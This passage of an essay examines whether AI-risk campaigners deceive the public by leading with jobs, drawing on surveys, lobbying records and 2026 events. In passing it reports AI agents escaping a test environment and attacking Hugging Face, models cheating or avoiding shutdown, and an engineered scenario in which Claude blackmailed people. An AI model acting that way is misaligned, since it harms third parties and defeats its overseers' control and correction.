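Another commenter thought people should be open about the danger but had no duty to call for a pause. He compared this with climate change, where scientists helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy did harm. The distinction is reasonable for someone who doubts a pause would work, but less convincing for someone who thinks a pause would be best and merely expects politicians to refuse. A doctor who believes surgery is a patient's best chance, but recommends only physiotherapy because she expects him to refuse surgery, has withheld something he would want to know. She could recommend physiotherapy and also tell him about the surgery.

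Neyman objected to the word "lying". He thought most people would not apply it to this kind of concealment, and that using it made the concealment sound as disgraceful as worse behaviour. He also thought people should accuse others of bad faith only on very strong evidence, because two people can't reason together if one treats everything the other says as a tactic. Neyman is right about the word on the traditional definition of a lie, but as Davis argued, people can also mislead with true sentences.

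### When does leaving something out deceive people?

Leahy and Alfour's definition also covers too much. One commenter gave the example of his weekly iron supplement. If he doesn't mention it in a short conversation, the other person will predictably assume he takes none, yet nobody would call him a liar.

Nobody is relying on the man with the iron supplements to mention them, but a senator who asks an expert about the dangers of AI is relying on her to mention the largest one she knows of. Later in the essay, Leahy and Alfour give a narrower description that avoids the problem. They condemn statements whose main purpose is to make people think the speaker believes something he doesn't. That is close to the ordinary definition of deception, and it doesn't cover the man with the supplements because he isn't trying to create any impression.

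Eli Tyre had met a number of people working on AI policy while helping to evaluate grants. In the comments, he wrote that he thought many of them said things they believed but left out other important beliefs that sounded too extreme or weird. In his example, they argued for regulating the most advanced models because such models could help someone make biological weapons. He was confident that most of them considered this a real danger, but they left out the possibility that AI itself would take over.

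Tyre drew the line at misleading answers to direct questions. If somebody asks such a person outright about an AI takeover, and her answer implies that the risk is lower than she privately thinks, he would count it as a lie. He guessed that many such people might answer that way but said he had no specific evidence.

Another commenter tried this rule on Jason Matheny, then the head of RAND, a research institute that advises governments. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked three witnesses about catastrophic risks from AI. People in the discussion who had watched the recording said that Peters used the word "apocalyptic" and that the first two witnesses indicated they didn't think the possibility needed much attention. Matheny said he didn't know, that it was a really difficult question, and that AGI might be nearer or further away than people thought.

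On one reading, the senator had asked whether the risk was real, and Matheny avoided the question. Tyre, who assumed that Matheny accepted the usual arguments about AI risk, thought the answer was at best misleading. But he wasn't sure it was a lie, because Matheny might have been describing what anyone could claim to know rather than giving his own estimate. On the other reading, Matheny was answering the question Peters had finished with, about how fast AI was advancing and when the harder problems might arrive, and "I don't know" is a sensible reply to that. The commenters who preferred the first reading pointed out that the other two witnesses had taken the question to be about danger.

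Nobody in the discussion knew what Matheny privately believed, so they couldn't establish whether he lied or deceived the senators. He lied about being uncertain only if he thought he knew the answer. He deceived the senators if he believed the danger was serious and wanted them to think otherwise. Under Leahy and Alfour's broad definition of lying, his intentions don't matter, so even an honest expression of uncertainty could be a lie if senators predictably misunderstood it. That is a good reason to reject the definition.

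Tyre did show that a cautious answer needn't be evasive. He suggested a reply in which an expert says that forecasts of this kind are very difficult and that he can't give a confident probability, but that he finds the concern about catastrophe credible. This takes about 20 seconds to say. An evasive answer may also backfire later. Another commenter imagined an AI disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks, after which officials learn that their advisers had expected something like it and ask why nobody told them.

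### Which worries move the public?

Campaigners who address the public have a further reason to leave out extinction: it seems to persuade few people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested this in the United States in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Two of the four researchers worked at the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety.

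On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages in a survey, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling, so each message came up about three times per person. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything highly.

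Messages about jobs scored best on average. Those about children also did very well, and their scores varied least. Messages about existential risk scored worst overall and came last or second to last in most groups, though 18-to-24-year-olds ranked them fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest existential risk scored badly because people push away thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with anything in their own lives. They acknowledge they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects.

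The method ranks the messages but doesn't show how much any of them achieves. If 12 in every 100 people would sign a petition after hearing about jobs, and 11 in every 100 after hearing about extinction, most people might still pick jobs every time when forced to choose. There was also no group that saw no message, and nobody had to sign anything. Three messages per theme is a small sample, so a single unpopular one can pull down the average, as happened with mental health. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

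Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with harms that people already care about and turning the resulting pressure into rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. For instance, they expect public anger over suicides linked to chatbots to help pass laws on safety testing, independent audits and legal liability. They warn that this won't happen by itself and that a campaign could win only age limits on chatbots, so campaigners have to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader regulation. The researchers aren't hiding this plan, since they published it under their own names, but few people who see a message about children will read the paper.

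### Ng's complaint about shopping for fears

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who wants faster AI development, objected in March 2026 to organisations that survey the public to find whatever message will turn people against AI. In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, although he deeply disagrees with them. When he hears an argument against AI, he considers its merits but also asks whether the people making it hold a consistent position or promote whatever they think will sway the public at the moment.

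Ng has a point, because a survey can show what frightens people but not whether their fear is justified. He draws a comparison with oil companies, which he says spent years spreading fear of nuclear power. But testing a message doesn't make it false. A hospital might test five accurate leaflets about a vaccine and print the one that persuades the most parents. Testing becomes dishonest when the campaigner would have used the winning message even if she didn't believe it.

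The letter cites a large study by a British group without naming it, and credits the AI Panic blog for pointing it out. The study was probably by Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements. In a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab had described how it would test which AI harms make people willing to sign petitions or join campaigns. Reletter's *AI PANIC* lists a post from the blog about a study whose title refers to which harms and risks "will mobilize the public to act".

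The LessWrong essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the lab's results. In March 2026 the researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms and measured how willing they were to act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so this was a better test of behaviour than the American survey. Its results also differ:

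| | Trippenbach and colleagues | Social Change Lab |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,063 Americans | 3,467 British adults |
| Task | Choose the most and least compelling messages | Read about a harm, then report willingness to act |
| Strongest theme | Jobs | Environmental harm (100 out of 100) |
| Jobs | First | 58 out of 100 |
| Environment | Not tested | First |
| Weakest theme | Existential risk | Human extinction (14 out of 100) |

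The index appears to set the strongest harm at 100 and score the others relative to it, so the score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people were willing to act. Ng's summary doesn't quite match either study. He says warfare and the environment did best and that job losses and harm to children also motivate people, but according to the LessWrong essay, the British trial did not cover children's use of AI companions. He may have been combining several sources.

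Both studies put extinction last, which is fair evidence that it is a weak opening for most audiences. Their results agree much less on what should replace it. The American study didn't offer the environment as an option. A British campaigner who followed the scores would lead with environmental harm, a subject on which false claims about water are already common.

### Does mentioning extinction spoil the rest of the message?

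Even if the fear of extinction is a weak opening argument, it can be harmless to mention it later. Hiding it makes tactical sense only if mentioning it at all does damage, for example by distracting people from problems that AI is already causing.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested for that distraction in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and others about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe but no less concerned about present problems such as bias and job losses, which still worried them much more.

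This removes one excuse for concealment but leaves the one that Leahy and Alfour kept hearing. The tactical advocate fears that if she mentions extinction, people will think she is a crank and stop listening to her about jobs. The Zurich participants read headlines, so the experiments don't show whether a campaigner loses credibility when she raises extinction herself. The experiments also measured worry rather than action, and in the British trial described on LessWrong, the harms that worried people weren't always the ones that moved them to act.

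More recent American research tested something closer to a campaigner's speech. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. The script began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks, including AI that threatens people by itself. In the first round, it cited warnings about those risks from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

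Before the second round, news broke that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new script replaced the executives' quotes with that story and included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction. Engagious reports a sizable effect on both liberals and conservatives, who no longer found the later warnings implausible. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded partly because viewers could connect it with Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War. The Hugging Face attack may have given people a first real event to connect with losing control of AI.

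This evidence is weaker than the experiments because focus groups are small, Engagious gives no sample size, and it changed more than one thing between rounds. It does suggest that a campaigner can begin with jobs and still be open about extinction. People in the first round supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That may reassure campaigners who would rather not mention extinction, but if the policies are popular either way, they have little to gain from hiding their reasons.

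The British and American surveys may already be out of date. In September 2026, a warning by an Anthropic researcher who had resigned spread widely. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people learned from it for the first time that AI researchers calculate the odds of extinction. Fortune (2026) points out that when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a similar warning in 2023, there was no public backlash over data centres to help it spread. If the backlash did help this time, popular complaints about AI and the fear of extinction may now be reinforcing each other.

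### Three campaigners who all talk about jobs

Anna, Ben and Clara all fear extinction more than anything else AI might do. Each gives a talk at a union hall and opens with the same sentence: "AI could put a lot of people in this town out of work."

Anna believes what she says about AI's threat to jobs. She thinks extinction would be much worse, but she opens with jobs because she and her audience both care about them. When a man asks what worries her most, she tells him. Her listeners may have assumed until then that jobs were her main concern, but she has not deceived anyone, because people don't usually expect a speaker to begin with her greatest fear.

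Whether Anna is deceiving people can also depend on what she asks for. Suppose she wants a law requiring companies to test their models before release, one of the measures on Trippenbach and colleagues' list. Parents alarmed by a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide have good reason to want such a law. It would do much less for a clerk in Anna's audience, since a model that passes every safety test can replace her just as well as one that fails. If Anna lets the clerk think the law would protect her job, Anna is misleading her about the law, even though she is sincere about jobs. A halt in AI development would fit Anna's argument about jobs better, because it would delay both job losses and catastrophe.

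Ben doesn't believe the sentence. He expects AI to create about as many jobs as it destroys, in this town and elsewhere, and he chose the line because it did well in a survey. His opinion is respectable. beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026) mentions a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, in which half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three growth. But he is still lying, because he wants the audience to believe something he thinks is false.

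Ben could avoid the lie by quoting a poll. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that six in ten people in Britain think AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates. If Ben quotes this to make his listeners expect the same, he is using a misleading truth. He could instead be honest and say that many people worry about their jobs, that he worries less than most, and that he has come to talk about something else. Ng's complaint applies fully to Ben, because he would have talked about water if that topic had scored higher.

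Clara, like Anna, does believe the sentence, and her talk is just as honest. Afterwards a reporter asks whether anything about AI frightens her more than job losses. She is afraid of sounding like a crank, so she says, "No, it's really about jobs." Her answer is a lie under any definition and breaks the rule Tyre proposed for policy staff. It also changes what her earlier silence means. Until the reporter asked, she might simply have been choosing a subject, but now she is protecting a false impression.

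Clara could have replied, "Yes, but tonight I'd like to talk about jobs." The reporter would probably have asked what the other fear was, and she could have told him or declined to discuss it. Declining might have hurt her credibility a little, but less than a lie that someone could expose by finding her old LessWrong posts. The lie also affects her colleagues, who have to repeat it, contradict her or refuse to answer if the reporter asks them the same question.

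Anna's case becomes harder if she is speaking for somebody else. Suppose a foundation that fears extinction looks for people who worry only about jobs, and pays them to campaign for limits on AI. Each speaker could truthfully answer any question about her own fears. But a resident who asked what the campaign was for would get the wrong answer from someone who believed it. If the foundation chose its speakers so that residents would get that answer, it is deceiving the residents through them, and probably deceiving the speakers as well. It could avoid this by telling the speakers why it is paying them and printing the reason on the leaflets.

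## What happens when advocates state alarming beliefs plainly?

Clara lied to the reporter because she expected the truth to make her sound like a crank. The argument for deceiving the public rests on the same assumption about advocates in general. If honest warnings persuade people well enough, a lie adds little except the risk of exposure. Nobody has sent frank advocates to one legislature and tactful ones to another and compared the results, so the evidence comes mainly from campaigners' own records and from 2026, when millions of people heard the warning in its bluntest form.

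### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares argued for frankness in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). Like Tyre, he thought many advocates in Washington talked about bioweapons when they were actually afraid of superintelligence. At a dinner with an elected official, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could start within three years.

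Soares used "courage" to mean naming the real worry, which an advocate can do politely. She can tell a senator that he needn't agree with her and offer to work with him on whatever they have in common. Soares also warned against trying to cause as much concern as possible.

His main evidence was the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he and Yudkowsky were about to publish. They approached about seven national-security professionals for endorsements. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. Nearly everyone they reached through a slight personal connection took the subject seriously. But few of the famous strangers they emailed replied, and most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book in private. These responses show that respected people will put their names to a blunt warning. They are weaker evidence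 about legislators, who risk more by speaking up than a retired official does by endorsing a book.

Soares and a friend disagreed about SB 1047, a California bill that would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend, who had helped write the bill, thought a slightly milder version might have become law. Soares had advised making it explicitly about extinction. He thought politicians saw the bill as an attempt to burden an ordinary industry, because people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask only for an annual report. He admitted that both of them had read the same events as support for what they already believed.

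One commenter doubted that a tougher bill would have won any extra votes, since companies and investors had lobbied against even the mild one. Soares didn't claim that candour was the best way to pass the bill. He recalled saying at the time that his version would be less likely to pass but would improve the public debate, though he acknowledged that this might be hindsight.

The same commenter thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that congressional staff had received him well as early as the summer of 2023. But he said that stories of AI models cheating or avoiding shutdown had persuaded people at least as much as the improvements. On either account, advocates were relying heavily on developments in AI.

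Another commenter couldn't honestly say "this is ridiculous and should stop", because he put the risk nearer 25% than 90% and thought that many ways of stopping AI would make matters worse. He compared himself with Iranian leftists who were right that the Shah's regime should end but hadn't considered what might replace it. His doubts are a good reason for him not to borrow Soares's slogans, but he can still say plainly that he sees a 25% chance of disaster and doesn't know which policy would help.

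A former organiser at PauseAI, a protest group, tried recruiting people through other complaints about AI. The organiser expected them to come round to the danger of extinction later, as people who become vegan for the environment often come round to the moral argument. A Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. The organiser now leads with extinction in everything. This was only one group's failure, and extinction was the least persuasive opening in the surveys, but it suggests that hiding the main worry does not reliably gain allies.

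### What did briefings of legislators achieve?

ControlAI, the group behind the truck in Parliament Square, briefs British legislators individually about extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 introductory briefings she delivered between September 2024 and February 2026. When she first showed the campaign's statement to several staffers and MPs, they all told her nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

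In a later assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza and a co-author count 125 signatories by May 2026, sixteen months after the group began approaching politicians it didn't know in Parliament. About three staff members did the work. About 48.5% of the politicians who met them and weren't already supporters signed. The two writers disclose that they belong to an organisation that works with ControlAI.

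The staffers' prediction was wrong, and this is the best evidence that legislators can hear the word "extinction" without disengaging. But the wording made signing easier. The sentence about extinction only reports what Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have said, and the statement asks for binding regulation, which the government had already promised. An MP could accept both without expecting AI to kill anyone. However, the statement also says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", so the MPs who signed did endorse a claim that it is dangerous.

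The figures also don't show that frankness worked better than tact. There was no comparison team that spoke to politicians in Parliament only about jobs, and politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. García Martínez does give a practical reason for telling everyone the same thing, which is that people soon notice when a message changes with the audience.

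The campaign has not yet changed the law. It led to two debates in the House of Lords and to an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not considered the amendment when lgonza wrote. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the MP Alex Sobel has introduced a private member's bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence. Such bills very rarely pass. According to lgonza, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers on AI, while ControlAI had about one. For comparison, Friends of the Earth won a climate law in three and a half years, but it had more than 100 staff, and the public already accepted that climate change was a problem.

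The best-known American account is *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by Akash and hath. Akash, who worked at the Center for AI Safety, held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. He had worried that they would dismiss extinction as science fiction, but most were curious and had no firm opinions. Often they seemed worried about extinction but were just glad that somebody else was working on it. Only about four cared a great deal and were also well placed to help pass a law.

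Akash's meetings with staffers were a weak test of blunt speech, because he mentioned loss of control in a longer list of dangers and rarely made it his main point. He later said he would emphasise it more. He also knew that staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and wouldn't tell him he had wasted their time, so he gave more weight to what they did afterwards. A minority followed up in ways such as sending him draft work or introducing him to colleagues. A commenter on his account, who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018, said that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen.

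### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They began by saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future" but that this isn't guaranteed (reproduced in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

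Some signatories were much blunter when speaking for themselves. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming acceleration of AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The letter's milder wording need not be deceptive, because a joint statement can include only what all its signatories accept. But Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter can't be read simply as employees telling the public what their employers wouldn't.

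Speaking still seemed risky to many signatories. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the day of publication. Of its 1,134 signatories, 267, or nearly a quarter, were anonymous.

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, in which its agents had also broken into at least one other company. According to Axios, pressure for a slowdown had been building since April, when Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model could find security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. In June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. So when employees signed the letter in July, at least one of their employers had already taken the same position publicly.

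### Why did Coxon's post spread so widely?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after four months there and longer at OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he added that executives choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Leahy and Alfour had accused people in AI safety of much the same.

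Earlier resignations had attracted far less attention. The first two rows below come from *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and Coxon's total comes from the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026).

| Who resigned | When | Warning | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in two days |
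| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September 2026 | AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade" | 169 million within five days |

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but the words he quotes from it don't mention anybody dying. Coxon's warning was both later and plainer than the other two, so plainness may explain some of the difference in reaction, but it can't explain all of it, because Hinton's equally plain warning in 2023 caused no comparable uproar.

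Coxon also had unusual support from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Coxon's claims are harder to dismiss as a resigning employee's grudge when a senior colleague who stayed agrees with them.

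The summer's incidents probably did more than either man to make people take the warning seriously. On 4 September, before Coxon had posted anything, the sponsors of three state AI-safety laws wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that the models' recent behaviour "should serve as a warning shot to us all". They asked the companies to slow down together. Coxon thought warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more workable, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. The focus groups, too, found extinction more believable once they heard about that attack.

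But the effects of the incidents and of candour are hard to separate, since the public learned about the break-ins largely because companies reported them. Hostility to data centres had also become the majority view that spring, and some of the warning's reach may have been luck. Lichtenberg mentions what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can start from something as trivial as which accounts repeat a post first, and it spreads true claims as readily as false ones. The 169 million views show that a blunt warning can reach an enormous audience without an invented incident, but they are not evidence that Coxon was right.

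### What did governments and companies do?

Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In early 2025 he had asked Elon Musk about killer robots annihilating humanity, in a tone Soares thought was rather dismissive. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence and arranged a briefing for other senators, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty.

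These were statements and proposals, not laws. *AI's economic reckoning* reports that many senior Democrats privately wanted to hold back the text of any bill on the most advanced AI until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House. A lie would have faced the same delay. The companies had acted sooner, but in response to the break-ins. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause its training. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added safeguards.

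Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then, as paddo puts it, published a plan to keep building. People can accept a warning completely and still think stopping alone would only give the lead to somebody worse. To change that belief, an advocate needs an argument about rivals and treaties, which an invented incident wouldn't provide.

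Plain warnings can also alarm people without telling them what to do. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's make the public anxious and unsure what to do next. A parliamentarian had made a similar complaint to García Martínez, interrupting her to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." So she now brings up specific next steps earlier in her briefings.

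### Is the alarm exaggerated, or paid for?

Some critics doubt that the warnings are honest. In "The AI Timelines Scam" (2019), Jessica Taylor, who had worked at the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, described a group that said human-level AI would probably arrive within twenty years but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help someone build it sooner. A colleague admired this as a lie that nobody could disprove. Taylor argued that predicting imminent AI brings in money and attention, as it had in earlier booms, while doubters gain little by speaking up. Progress in AI since 2019 has made the prediction look much more plausible. Her complaint about secrecy still stands, because a forecast can turn out to be right even if the forecaster had no good reason to offer at the time.

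Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the AI Panic blog, argues that a few rich donors, many of them close to effective altruism, have funded a large network of organisations that spread fear of extinction. The donors and grants are real, but donors usually look for people who already agree with them, so a grant is weak evidence that its recipient is insincere. There is also plenty of money on the other side. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024.

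One of Weiss-Blatt's complaints was that the story of Claude's blackmail misled people, because researchers had engineered the scenario to produce the blackmail. She is right about how the scenario was designed, but Anthropic disclosed this itself in its system card. Her complaint is fair against the news stories and advocates that left this out, and much weaker against the people who ran the test.

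Paid online videos can deceive viewers even if every claim in them is true. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, funds creators who make videos about AI's dangers, and ControlAI has sponsored videos on popular channels. A viewer who sees five favourite presenters warn about AI in one month may think they reached the same conclusion independently. If they tell her who paid them, she can take that into account. A presenter who hides the payment, or doesn't believe the script, is deceiving her.

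Critics made a similar charge about the Coxon episode. Axios reports that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or calculated fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. The marketing charge fits Coxon poorly. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* adds that he quit two months before the vesting date and still holds shares in OpenAI, so he has no obvious financial reason to attack both companies. None of this shows what Hubinger's motives were.

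Coxon did overgeneralise, though. He wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but later in the same thread he said that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed the risks. He also told Axios that he had never personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals. Other people then exaggerated on both sides. In paddo's summary, Hubinger's ten years became "this decade", which has only about four years left. Newport quotes Hubinger's post accurately, but his title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, presents an estimate of risk as a threat.

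### AI 2027 and the cost of a sincere date

Sincere forecasters can lose credibility too. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake humanity. In it, AI can do the work of the best programmers by March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Nearly everybody dies in one of the two endings. The scenario reached people in power, and Soares mentions that J.D. Vance had read it.

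The AI 2027 authors never thought human-level AI was more likely than not to arrive by 2027. When they published, Kokotajlo thought it as likely to arrive after 2028 as before, and some of his co-authors expected it later. In November 2025 he said that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the story and that his estimate was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested that they change the name.

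Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the story's pace on the things they could measure. At that pace, the programming milestone would arrive in about March 2028, a year late. In April, after further progress, Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their dates earlier again, by more than a year.

These dates moved in both directions, and the authors explained each change by pointing to new evidence about AI, though critics can fairly say that a forecast that keeps moving is hard to refute. Fauci, by contrast, raised his herd-immunity figure partly because the polls had changed. As the arithmetic of false alarms showed, listeners forgive an honest mistake far more readily than a lie, provided they can tell which it was. Grading a forecast publicly helps them tell, but most people who remember only the title will never see the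 grades. The authors would have lost less credibility if the title *AI 2027* had not included a date they thought was probably too early.

If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within ten years is 10%, there is a 90% chance that humanity will still be here in 2036, and many people will then remember him as having been wrong. Axios also points out that researchers may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while other people hear a risk that they would never accept from an aeroplane. An advocate can reduce both misunderstandings by also stating the 90% chance of survival and by predicting earlier developments, as *AI 2027* did, so that people can check her judgment before the ten years are up.
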